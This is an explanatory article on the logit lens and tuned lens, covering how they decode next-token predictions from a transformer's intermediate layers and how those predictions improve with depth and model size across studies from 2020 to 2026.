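# The logit lens and the tuned lens: how well a language model's intermediate layers predict the next token, by depth and model size

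## How the two lenses turn a middle layer into a prediction

The logit lens and the tuned lens are two methods for reading a next-token prediction out of a language model's intermediate layers. The usual kind of language model, a transformer, passes text through a stack of layers and gives its prediction only at the top. Both methods take the vector of numbers that the model holds partway up the stack and turn it into probabilities for the next token. By doing this at every layer, researchers can measure how good the prediction is after a quarter or half of the layers, and compare small models with large ones. The pseudonymous author nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (2020). Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023).

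A poor prediction from a middle layer can mean either that the layer does not yet contain the information that determines the next token, or that the lens decodes the layer's vector incorrectly. Researchers developed the tuned lens because the logit lens often decodes these vectors incorrectly.

### From tokens to probabilities

A token is a word or a fragment of one. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which nostalgebraist tried the method, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. The model starts by looking up a vector for each token in the text, 1,600 numbers long in the largest version, and then sends these vectors through 48 layers. Each layer computes an update for every token position and adds it to the vector already there:

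$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the vector for one token position at a given depth, and $F_\ell$ is what the layer adds to it. The hidden state is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, a running sum that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer's attention heads move information between positions, while the rest of the layer works on one position at a time.

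After the last layer, the model applies LayerNorm, which brings the hidden state to a standard mean and size, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This matrix holds one vector for each vocabulary item, and the multiplication gives each item a score, called a logit. The further the hidden state points along a token's vector, the higher that token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total.

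Two numbers measure how good such a prediction is. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability given to the token that actually came next. Spreading the probability evenly over ten candidates, with the right one among them, gives a perplexity of 10, so lower is better. KL divergence compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the vocabulary:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

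KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree exactly, and it grows when $q$ puts little probability on tokens that $p$ favors. Usually $p$ is the model's final prediction and $q$ is the one decoded from a lower layer. Perplexity compares a prediction with the actual text, whereas KL divergence compares it with the model's final output. A layer that reproduces a wrong final answer therefore has a KL divergence near zero but a high perplexity.

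### The logit lens

Every layer adds to the same vector, so one can simply apply the model's last step early:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

The method needs no training and no data. To see what it leaves out, Belrose and colleagues unroll the update rule. From the same hidden state, the full model computes

$$\text{LayerNorm}\big[h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell) + F_{\ell+1}(h_{\ell+1}) + \dots + F_L(h_L)\big]\,W_U$$

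and the logit lens is this expression with every $F$ set to zero. It gives the prediction that the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

nostalgebraist ran the lens over a stretch of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Then came shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register, and after those better ones, though some of these phases were sometimes missing. For the fragment "aut", an early guess completed it as "autoreceptor" and later layers settled on the correct "autoregressive". After "model with 175" an early guess was "million", and the final answer was a comma where the abstract has "billion", so the layers were converging on the model's answer and not on the truth. In most cases the token that finished on top was already among the leading candidates by the middle layers. All of this comes from plots of a handful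 of passages, with no averages over a large body of text.

A hidden state begins as the vector of the current token, and GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up tokens and to score them, so the lens applied before the first layer returns more or less the input token. nostalgebraist expected the lower layers to resemble the input and the upper layers to resemble the output, with a gradual change in between. Instead, after a single layer the decoded distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input. Commenters pointed out that KL divergence is not a true distance and suggested measuring from the input's side as well. In an addendum that does this, the jump is much smaller. The input token drops from the top of the list but often keeps a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000, so the hidden state still carries information about it.

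Elhage and colleagues give some reason to expect this. Information written into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, and in large models the token vectors occupy a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. This leaves plenty of room for content that barely affects a vocabulary readout. nostalgebraist also cautioned from the start that the lens shows only some of what is going on.

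One prompt explains in its first sentence what people mean when they say "plasma", then repeats the words "when people say" in its second, so the obvious next word is "plasma". GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but the word ranked poorly in the decoded list until the very last layers, where it reached the top. nostalgebraist could not explain how the model recovered it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) later described a mechanism that could explain this. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises that token's score. If such a head was at work here, the hidden state at the end of the prompt did not need to contain "plasma" until the head copied it from its earlier position. The addendum's plots are consistent with this, since the first "plasma" stays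 unusually well ranked at its own position. The mechanism does not explain why the copying happens so late in GPT-2.

A commenter on the post noted that Kao, Wu and colleagues had invented essentially the same technique a few months earlier, in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020). They fed each hidden layer of BERT, a model that learns to fill in masked words, to the model's own output layer with no further training. In most of the variants they tried, the middle layers recovered more than 80% of the input tokens, with BERT-large the main exception. BERT is trained to reconstruct text, not to predict the next token, so the result doesn't show when a next-token prediction forms.

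### Why it works at all

The logit lens may not produce sensible predictions from a middle layer, even when the layer holds the necessary information. nostalgebraist imagines a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector arbitrarily. The model loses no information and its output is identical to GPT-2's, but the logit lens gives meaningless predictions at every layer except the last.

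Two features of training make this less likely. Because each layer computes $h + F(h)$, the easiest thing for a layer to learn is to leave the vector $h$ unchanged, so the layout of information tends to carry over from one layer to the next unless there is a reason to change it. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, also favors many small changes over one large one. For example, ten weights of size 1 add 10 to the penalty, while a single weight of size 10 adds 100. Together, these suggest that the vector moves toward the answer gradually and in a stable set of coordinates.

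Belrose and colleagues tested whether layers refine the prediction gradually in Pythia 6.9B, one of a suite of models in many sizes. At every layer, at least 95% of updates pointed in a direction that lowers the prediction error. The alignment was weak (the absolute cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05) but far stronger than it would be for random vectors with the same number of dimensions. They also deleted layers one at a time. Only deleting the first layer did serious damage, which is consistent with the jump that nostalgebraist saw there.

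The assumption that coordinates stay stable across layers is harder to support. Kao and colleagues doubted that residual connections and LayerNorm alone could explain their result, because BERT-base and BERT-large both have these features, yet the readout worked far better on one than on the other. The logit lens fails outright on several model families released after GPT-2, and even where it works, it systematically favors some vocabulary items.

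### Two faults

The first fault lies in the zeros. Suppose that the later layers, whatever the text, tend to add some constant vector $m$ on top of their text-specific contributions. The final LayerNorm and $W_U$ have then only ever operated on hidden states that include $m$, and a middle state arrives without it. Zero is an arbitrary stand-in for the missing updates; their average would be a better one. Belrose and colleagues therefore replace the zeros with a learned offset, one vector $b_\ell$ per layer:

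$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The other fault is representational drift, in which the way hidden states encode the same information changes gradually from layer to layer. An offset cannot help with this because it shifts every hidden state by the same amount.

Part of the drift comes from a few extreme dimensions, which Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called rogue dimensions. In GPT-2, BERT and two other models, one to five dimensions were so far from zero and varied so much that they dominated the usual measures of similarity between hidden states. Such dimensions are spread unevenly across layers. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found 36 outliers among the 5,120 dimensions of Pythia 12B's last layer, and most of the 36 were not outliers in earlier layers. These dimensions raise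 the scores of common words such as "the". Setting them to zero cut the model's next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect. A logit lens on a middle layer would therefore decode a vector that does not yet have most of this boost to common words.

How much this matters probably depends on the model. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dimensions that dominate similarity do not also dominate behavior. Macocco and colleagues found that removing the outliers reduced performance by less than half a percentage point in two of the eight models they examined, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B.

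The drift also affects dimensions other than the outliers. For each layer of Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how every pair of dimensions varies together across tokens. They compared layers by treating each matrix as one long vector and taking the cosine of the angle between two of them, where 1 means the same pattern. Two outlier dimensions, which appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison. With those removed, similarity fell smoothly as the layers got farther apart. The final layer's covariance often differs sharply even from that of the layers just below it, which is a problem for the logit lens because $W_U$ fits the final layer's layout.

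### The tuned lens

To correct for a changed layout, the hidden state needs a change of coordinates before decoding, and a matrix $A_\ell$ supplies it:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ is the translator for layer $\ell$. It can undo any rotation, shift or stretch between that layer and the last, which are the changes that the documentation of FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* software gives as the reason for training one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the matrix as the identity plus a correction, and this makes the kinship plain: with the correction and the offset both at zero, the tuned lens is the logit lens. (The Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also inserts a matrix at this point, but computes it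 from the model's derivatives.)

A translator trained for one layer also works on neighboring layers, with only a modest loss. In Pythia 12B, using one layer's translator on another caused a larger loss when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78), so the covariance comparison seems to reflect the change of layout that translators correct.

The tuned lens trains only the translator and reuses the model's own final layer norm and unembedding matrix. One could instead train a new unembedding matrix for each layer, but for Pythia 12B, which has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, each matrix would have about 250 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a translator. Belrose and colleagues found that the larger matrix also needed considerably more training and often ended with worse perplexity.

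A translator's training target matters more than its size. Belrose and colleagues train each translator to minimize the KL divergence from the model's own final distribution to the lens's distribution, rather than to predict the true next token, even though perplexity measures success at predicting that token. Training on true tokens would reward a translator for using any helpful information in the hidden state, including information that the model itself never uses. Its score would then reflect what the translator had learned as well as what the model had. Matching the final distribution removes that reward, because the best translator also reproduces the model's errors.

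*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that a map trained to resemble the final output may hide intermediate steps that differ from it.

Training leaves the model's weights frozen and starts each translator as the identity, so the tuned lens initially gives the same output as the logit lens. Gradient descent with momentum then trains the translators for 250 steps of $2^{18}$ (262,144) tokens each, a total of about 65 million tokens, with a learning rate that falls linearly and a weight decay of $10^{-3}$. Where they could, Belrose and colleagues drew the text from the validation set of the model's own pretraining data and kept a separate part for evaluation. Training a full set of translators took under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs.

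### A toy example

In a toy example, a model has two-dimensional hidden states, no LayerNorm, and a three-word vocabulary. The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, 0) for "the". In one context, the true next token is "cat", the final hidden state is (2, 0), and the hidden state halfway through the layers is (0, 2).

| Readout | State decoded | cat | dog | the | Perplexity |
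|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | (2, 0) | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 1.15 |
| Logit lens, middle layer | (0, 2) | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 9.4 |
| Translator, middle layer | (2, 0) | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 1.15 |

The logit lens scores the middle state at 0 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "the". After the softmax, "cat" has a probability of 0.107, for a perplexity of 9.4. A uniform guess over the three words would have a perplexity of 3, so by this measure the middle layer's prediction is worse than chance. A translator that rotates the state clockwise by 90 degrees turns (0, 2) into (2, 0) and recovers the final prediction exactly, so the middle state already contained the information that the logit lens failed to decode.

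With a single context, an offset of (2, −2) would have worked just as well as the rotation. In a second context, the true token is "dog", the final state is (0, 2) and the middle state is (−2, 0). The same rotation gives (0, 2), which again matches the final layer, but the offset gives (0, −2), which ranks "dog" last. If the middle state were instead (0, 2) in both contexts, no translator could give them different predictions. The best one would predict the average of the two final predictions, about 0.49 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog". The high perplexity would then come from the hidden state itself, so more tuning would not lower it.

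## Perplexity measured layer by layer in small and large models

Belrose and colleagues measured the perplexity of both lenses at every layer of models from several families, the largest with 20 billion parameters. They scored each model on a random sample of 16.4 million tokens of validation text. Their main comparison covers the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, which the research group EleutherAI trained with the same architecture, data and code, so the differences between them come mostly from size.

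With the tuned lens, perplexity falls from layer to layer toward the model's final value and stays below the logit lens's perplexity throughout. The tuned lens curves also vary less between models, which means much of the difference among the logit lens curves must come from how that lens decodes the layers.

The results are curves only. Belrose and colleagues fit no scaling law, meaning a formula that would predict perplexity from model size and depth.

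In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained translators for the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, using fewer parameters than the original translators, and measured their KL divergence from the model's final prediction. The divergence averaged 1.02 over the first four layers and 0.60 over all twelve, which implies about 0.39 over the last eight. At the last layer it was 0.04. If these figures use natural logarithms and GPT-2's final probabilities matched the true frequencies of the text, the lens's perplexity would be about 2.8 times the model's own in the first four layers, 1.5 times in the last eight and 1.04 times at the last layer.

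### Where the logit lens fails

The tuned lens also has much lower perplexity in GPT-2, in EleutherAI's older GPT-Neo models and in Meta's OPT models. (Belrose and colleagues left out OPT 350M, which applies LayerNorm after each update instead of before it, because both lenses are designed mainly for the other arrangement.) How badly the logit lens does depends on the family. It works reasonably well on GPT-2, but in 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracts little of use from GPT-Neo, and tried to repair it by running the middle hidden state through the model's last layer before decoding:

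$$\text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)]\,W_U$$

This should help if much of the conversion from the hidden state to the output layout happens in the last layer. However, the last layer was trained on states from the layer just below it, and a state from much lower down may be quite different. The repair works only partly. On a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the extended lens gives no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32, whereas the tuned lens does.

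The logit lens fails in another way on the multilingual model BLOOM and on OPT 125M. In more than half of their layers, its top prediction is often the input token. Text seldom repeats a token immediately, so a confident prediction of the input token produces a very high perplexity. That perplexity mostly reflects how strongly the hidden state still represents the current token. The same state may well contain a good prediction of the next token in directions that the unembedding matrix does not pick up.

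Belrose and colleagues tested both lenses on BLOOM 560M, with and without the model's last layer in the readout. The tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity than the logit lens either way, so training a translator and keeping the last layer are separate improvements that can be combined. They kept the last layer for GPT-Neo and dropped it for Pythia, GPT-NeoX-20B, GPT-2 and OPT. The GPT-Neo curves are not directly comparable with the others, because a readout that contains a whole transformer layer is a stronger decoder than an affine map.

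### Bias toward some tokens

Even where the logit lens gives sensible predictions, it favors some vocabulary items over others. To measure this lens bias, Belrose and colleagues average the lens's probability for each token over a whole dataset, do the same for the final layer, and take the KL divergence between the two averages:

$$D_{KL}\big(p(v)\,\|\,q_\ell(v)\big), \qquad p(v) = \mathbb{E}_x[p(v\mid x)], \quad q_\ell(v) = \mathbb{E}_x[q_\ell(v\mid x)]$$

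In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens has a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the last layer kept in the readout. At 4 bits, the lens gives tokens one sixteenth of the probability that the final layer gives them, on a geometric average weighted by how often the model predicts them. The final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The smaller model often predicts the wrong token in a given context, but overall it predicts each token about as often as the larger model does.

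Averaging the predictions before comparing them cannot raise the KL divergence, so the 4 to 5 bits are a lower bound on the average divergence between the lens's individual predictions and the model's. If the model's final probabilities were accurate, a bias of 4 bits would make the lens's perplexity at least 16 times the model's.

Belrose and colleagues use a betting argument to explain why bias matters. A rational forecaster's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction, because anyone who expects to raise a probability later has reason to raise it now. Suppose that a lens gives "the" an average probability of 1%, while "the" actually makes up 4% of the text. At every position, a gambler buys a ticket that pays one dollar if the next token is "the", at the price implied by the lens's probability. The tickets cost one cent and pay back four cents on average, so the gambler's expected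 profit grows without limit, even if the gambler never reads the text. When the logit lens shows "the" becoming more likely from one layer to the next, the bias may be shrinking, in which case the change is not evidence that the model has learned something from the context.

The argument assumes that a middle layer's prediction should behave like a belief. But the training loss depends only on the model's final output, so a middle layer can give "the" too little weight as long as a later layer corrects it. The late outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues found, which raise the scores of common words, may make this correction. In that case, some of the bias is a real feature of how the model computes, and the tuned lens hides it by making the correction early.

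The tuned lens has much lower bias, as expected, because its training penalizes any systematic difference from the final layer. Low bias alone doesn't make a lens accurate, because a lens that ignored the text and always gave each token its average frequency would have no bias but a very high perplexity.

### Translators on other layers and other models

Each point on a tuned lens curve comes from its own translator, so a fall in perplexity between two layers could come from a better translator rather than a better hidden state. Belrose and colleagues' transfer tests in Pythia 12B suggest that this is a minor problem for neighboring layers. If one translator works almost equally well for two adjacent layers, any sizable difference in perplexity between them comes mainly from the hidden states.

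The loss from using another layer's translator is higher when the translator is trained on a layer with the two outlier dimensions and tested on a layer without them than the other way around. This is plausibly because the translator has learned to rely on values that the second layer lacks.

Translators also transfer to fine-tuned models. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA 13B. They combined translators trained on LLaMA with Vicuna's own unembedding matrix, and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna directly. Both lenses were trained on RedPajama, an open copy of LLaMA's training data. On conversations from Anthropic's Helpful Harmless dataset, they found no significant difference between the two. On RedPajama, the transferred lens had a KL divergence at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. At four bytes per token, that is 1.2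 bits per token, enough to more than double a perplexity. The transferred lens still did far better than the logit lens, so fine-tuning seems to leave most of the layout of the hidden states intact.

### What a comparison of sizes can show

A larger model usually has a lower final perplexity, and its perplexity may well be lower at every depth, but it doesn't necessarily get close to its own final prediction any sooner. Suppose a small model has a perplexity of 40 halfway through its layers and 20 at the end, while a large one has 20 halfway through and 8 at the end. At the midpoint, the large model has half the small model's perplexity, but it is further from its own final perplexity, at 2.5 times that value compared with 2 times for the small model. Comparing each layer with the same model's final layer, using the ratio of perplexities or the KL divergence, shows how much of the prediction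 is complete at that depth.

The comparison between models also depends on whether depth is measured by layer index or as a fraction of the model's total layers. Belrose and colleagues plot perplexity against layer index. Pythia 160M has 12 layers and Pythia 12B has 36, so layer 12 is the end of the small model but a third of the way through the large one. Larger models do not always have more layers, since Pythia 410M has 24 and Pythia 1B has 16. Using relative depth aligns the first and last layers of the models, but it assumes that each stage of processing takes up the same fraction of the layers in every model.

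Evidence from newer models suggests that not all the stages get longer in deeper models. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* examines the translators in eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It finds the hidden-state directions that each translator's matrix corrects most, and measures how similar these directions are between adjacent layers. The similarity rises, levels off and then falls, which divides the layers into three phases that cover on average 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth. Most of the extra layers in deeper models belong to the middle phase. For each added layer, this phase grows by 0.89 layers in Qwen2.5 and 0.62 in OLMo2, while the last phase grows by 0.00 and 0.11. If this is right, the last phase takes up a smaller fraction of a deeper model. A plot against relative depth would then show the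 deeper model changing later and more abruptly than a shallower one, even if the last few layers do the same work in both. The slopes are rough estimates because they come from only four models in each family.

The decoder also grows with model size. A translator's matrix is square and as wide as the hidden state, so it has about 0.6 million entries at a width of 768 (Pythia 160M) and 26 million at 5,120 (Pythia 12B). The larger model's matrix has 44 times as many parameters, which could explain some of its lower perplexity at middle layers. This is an inference from the matrix sizes, and Belrose and colleagues do not test it.

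An experiment by Pettyjohn and colleagues gives an indirect idea of how much decoder size can matter. They replace the full matrix with the identity plus a correction of limited rank, where the rank is the number of independent directions that the correction can change. On GPT-2 Small they varied the rank while leaving the model itself the same:

| Rank of the correction | Parameters, relative to a full translator | Mean KL divergence over 12 layers |
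|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1% | 0.799 |
| 32 | 8.3% | 0.696 |
| 64 | 16.7% | 0.600 |
| 128 | 33.3% | 0.574 |
| Full matrix | 100% | 0.543 |

Cutting the parameters by a factor of 48, about the size ratio between the two Pythia translators, raised the KL divergence by almost half. Most of the increase came at the low ranks, and going from rank 64 to the full matrix lowered the divergence by only 0.057. So a decoder's size affects the curve noticeably, but with diminishing returns. The comparison is imperfect because a wider model also has more dimensions to realign, which takes up some of the larger matrix.

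The training budget, by contrast, may make large models look worse than they are. Belrose and colleagues train translators of every size on the same number of tokens, so the largest ones get the least data per parameter and may finish training further from their best possible values.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between families because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 items and BLOOM's more than 250,000. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions per page, so its perplexity per token can be higher even when it predicts the whole text equally well. The families also differ in how closely the evaluation text matches their training data. Belrose and colleagues had no public validation set for BLOOM or GPT-2, so they used validation text from the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. The Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B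 curves are the best evidence on size because they avoid both problems.

### Newer models

Since the 2023 measurements, several groups have trained lenses on newer models. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) used the original recipe to train lenses on three models that accept both images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-7B. They evaluated the lenses on 16.4 million tokens from the test split of a version of the Pile without copyrighted text, and plotted the results against relative depth. Their work shows that the recipe can be applied to newer architectures. The three models are close in size and come from different developers, so their curves are of little use for judging the effect of scale.

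Fedzechkina and colleagues also used the lenses to follow the probability of "yes" when a model answers whether some object is in an image. The probability fluctuated considerably in the early and middle layers before settling, and the more likely answer switched between "yes" and "no" more often when the image was noisy or the object inconspicuous. Because a perplexity curve averages over millions of tokens, it can fall smoothly even when many individual predictions fluctuate. Some of the fluctuation in the "yes" probability may come from the lens, because its translators learned only from text.

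*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* is a rare case in which the correct probabilities are known.

This 2026 paper tests models on sequences from hidden Markov models, simple random processes whose true next-token probabilities can be calculated exactly. It plots the tuned lens's KL divergence from those probabilities at each layer, for two sizes each of Qwen 3.5 (4B and 9B), Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Gemma 4 (E2B and E4B). The true probabilities for ordinary text are unknown, so there a lens can be compared only with the token that came next or with the model's own output. However, these artificial sequences are very unlike the models' training text.

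*A Geometric Perspective* extends the full-matrix method from 20 billion parameters to 32 billion. It uses the same training recipe for all eight models, with 500 steps instead of the 250 that Belrose and colleagues used, and the loss on held-out text stayed close to the training loss at every layer. The paper reports the share of positions at which the lens's top token matches the model's final prediction. For the tuned lens, this share after the first layer is about 20% in one passage and 28% to 33% in another, and it rises to about 56% in the middle phase. The logit lens starts at about 1%, stays between 3% and 10% in the middle phase, and reaches 30% to 50% only in the last phase.

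The paper concludes that the earliest layers already contain predictive information in a form that the logit lens cannot read. A simpler explanation could account for part of the early-layer result. After one layer, the hidden state still mostly encodes the current token, which is sometimes enough to guess the next one, as with "United" and "States". A trained translator can learn such pairs from the model's outputs, even if the model has not started to form a prediction at that layer.

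*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that early layers rank common tokens first and later layers replace them with ones that fit the context. The paper interprets the common tokens as statistical guesses by the model. But a tuned lens would also decode common tokens from a state with no useful information, because the translator could then do no better than output the average of the model's final predictions.

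Full matrices become impractical for still larger models. Pettyjohn and colleagues used rank-64 corrections to train 482 lenses on LLaMA-3.3-70B, covering the residual stream and the inputs and outputs of the components within each layer. They had no full-matrix lens to compare with at this size, so they tested the lenses on applications, including the detection of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input to divert it from its task. On questions from the science dataset ARC-Easy, the trained lenses scored 0.80 and the logit lens 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

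Fixing the rank also reverses the decoder problem by giving the larger model a relatively weaker decoder. Rank 64 is 8% of the width of GPT-2 Small but less than 1% of the width of LLaMA-3.3-70B. Pettyjohn and colleagues also ran eight training steps on LLaMA-3.1-405B, using 96 GPUs. The run showed that training at this scale is feasible, but eight steps are far too few for a usable perplexity curve. The researchers leave fully trained lenses for models beyond 70 billion parameters to future work.

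## How early intermediate predictions agree with the final one

Several studies score a layer by how closely its prediction matches the model's final one, rather than by its perplexity. They measure this with the KL divergence between the two predictions or the number of top-ranked tokens the two have in common.

Scoring a middle layer by accuracy can give a different result from scoring it by agreement with the final output, because a middle layer is sometimes right where the final layer is wrong. *Darkness Visible* (2026) followed 204,800 tokens through a 12-layer model. The tuned lens ranked the correct token first at some layer for 47% of them, but the model's final accuracy was 39%. At the other 8% of positions, an earlier layer's top prediction was correct but the final layer's was not, so the earlier prediction adds to that layer's accuracy and lowers its agreement with the final output.

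### Where agreement begins

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B on 10 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. They measured the KL divergence between the intermediate and final predictions, and the overlap between their top five tokens. From about the middle of the network, the divergence falls and the overlap rises sharply.

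Measurements that don't use a lens also change at about this depth, which suggests that more is happening than the hidden state taking on its final layout. Each layer's update becomes much smaller relative to the hidden state. The cosine similarity between the update and the hidden state goes from mostly negative to positive, suggesting that layers switch from erasing information to strengthening what is there. Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers one at a time by passing the hidden state through unchanged. Skipping a layer in the second half still changed the prediction for the current token but had little effect on later tokens. They conclude that the first half of the network gathers and combines information, and that the second half mainly refines the current prediction.

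The smaller Llama and Qwen 3 models in the study behave similarly. Qwen 3 32B is an exception, because its layers up to around layer 40 seem to accumulate information without building on one another.

To find out what deeper models do with their extra layers, Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. With 28 and 48 layers, that makes 1,344 maps. They scored each map $f_{lm}$ by its relative error:

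$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{14B} - f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5B})\rVert}{\lVert h_l^{14B}\rVert}$$

The small model's hidden states best predicted the larger model's layers at the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps. If it used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, the small model's hidden states would be expected to predict those layers badly.

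The test covered only one pair of models, and its result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Two models that read the same tokens and make similar predictions will resemble each other in their first and last layers. If their hidden states change gradually in between, their middle layers will tend to match in order too. The error also covers the whole vector, so new computation in a few directions would hardly affect it.

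Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) provide better support in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. They measured the angle between the hidden states before and after each layer. In Pythia 410M, the middle layers rotate the hidden state by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. The hidden states of the other 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, stop changing early. Across the Pythia models, the average angle is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so doubling the depth roughly halves the rotation per layer and leaves the total about the same.

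Extra layers do still lower the loss. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 data points from DeepMind's Chinchilla models with a formula that separates width $m$, depth $\ell$ and the amount of training data $D$:

$$\text{loss} = E + a\,m^{-\alpha} + b\,\ell^{-\beta} + c\,D^{-\gamma}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data were. The fitted depth exponent $\beta$ is 1.2 ± 0.3, so the depth-dependent part of the loss also shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to depth. Liu and colleagues suggest that many similar layers each make slightly different errors, which partly cancel.

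Protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words, show much the same pattern. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied 26 models from seven families. Tuned-lens predictions diverge less from the final output as depth increases, and the top amino acid is often fixed well before the last layer. Agreement by chance is also more likely here, because there are only about 20 amino acids. In one family, ESM3, the later layers contribute most to the prediction.

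### Effective depth in models of different sizes

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) reduced each such curve to a single number for Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. This number, the effective depth, is the layer where a model shifts from building its prediction to refining it. By the KL criterion, it is where the logit lens's divergence from the final output drops below half its maximum. By the overlap criterion, it is where the top-five overlap first exceeds 0.3. A third criterion, which needs no lens, uses the layer where the cosine similarity between the update and the hidden state turns positive.

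Hu and colleagues describe the ratio of effective depth to number of layers as stable across model sizes. Below are their results for the base models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations for short passages. The number of layers above the effective depth, calculated from their figures, is in parentheses.

| Base model | Layers | KL ratio | Overlap ratio | Cosine ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
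| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 0.75 (7) | 0.86 (4) | 0.61 (11) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 0.86 (4) | 0.89 (3) | 0.61 (11) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.85 (7) | 0.96 (2) | 0.58 (20) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.95 (3) | 0.97 (2) | 0.69 (20) |

The cosine ratio is roughly stable up to at least 14B, but the two lens ratios vary with model size. By the KL criterion, the refining stage shrinks from a quarter of the network in the smallest model to a twentieth in the largest. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a mild increasing trend in these ratios and call the lens criteria somewhat unstable.

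As the models go from 28 to 64 layers, the number of layers remaining after either lens criterion is met does not grow. That number looks closer to constant than to a fixed fraction of the network's depth. *A Geometric Perspective* likewise finds that the last phase of the Qwen2.5 models does not get longer in deeper models.

Four models are limited evidence, however. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, so the number of layers can't explain the rise from 0.75 to 0.86 between them. These two are also specialized math models, while the larger two are general ones. The instruction-tuned versions are general models at every size, and their KL ratios on HellaSwag are 0.79, 0.93, 0.85 and 0.95, from smallest to largest. The largest model still has the highest ratio, but the ratio no longer rises steadily with size. On GSM8K, the base models' KL ratios are closer together, between 0.82 and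 0.91.

The thresholds can also make estimates of effective depth unreliable. For a 1.5B model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the KL ratio on GSM8K is 0.07, which puts the effective depth at layer 1, but the overlap ratio on the same problems is 0.86. The KL divergence was probably so high at the lowest layer that it had already fallen below half of its maximum by the next layer.

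When the divergence has fallen to half its maximum, the lens can still match the final prediction very poorly. If the divergence peaks at 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), then at 5 nats the lens gives tokens about 1/150 of their final probability, on a weighted geometric average. An overlap of 0.3 means the two lists share one or two tokens out of five.

### Later convergence or worse decoding

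Both studies use the raw logit lens, so a high ratio could mean either that a large model forms its prediction late or that it forms the prediction earlier but represents it in a way the unembedding matrix can't decode. The second is probably a large part of the explanation. *A Geometric Perspective* found that in the middle layers of the Qwen2.5 models, the tuned lens matches the final top token far more often than the logit lens does, so much of the final prediction is apparently available well before the logit lens criteria are met.

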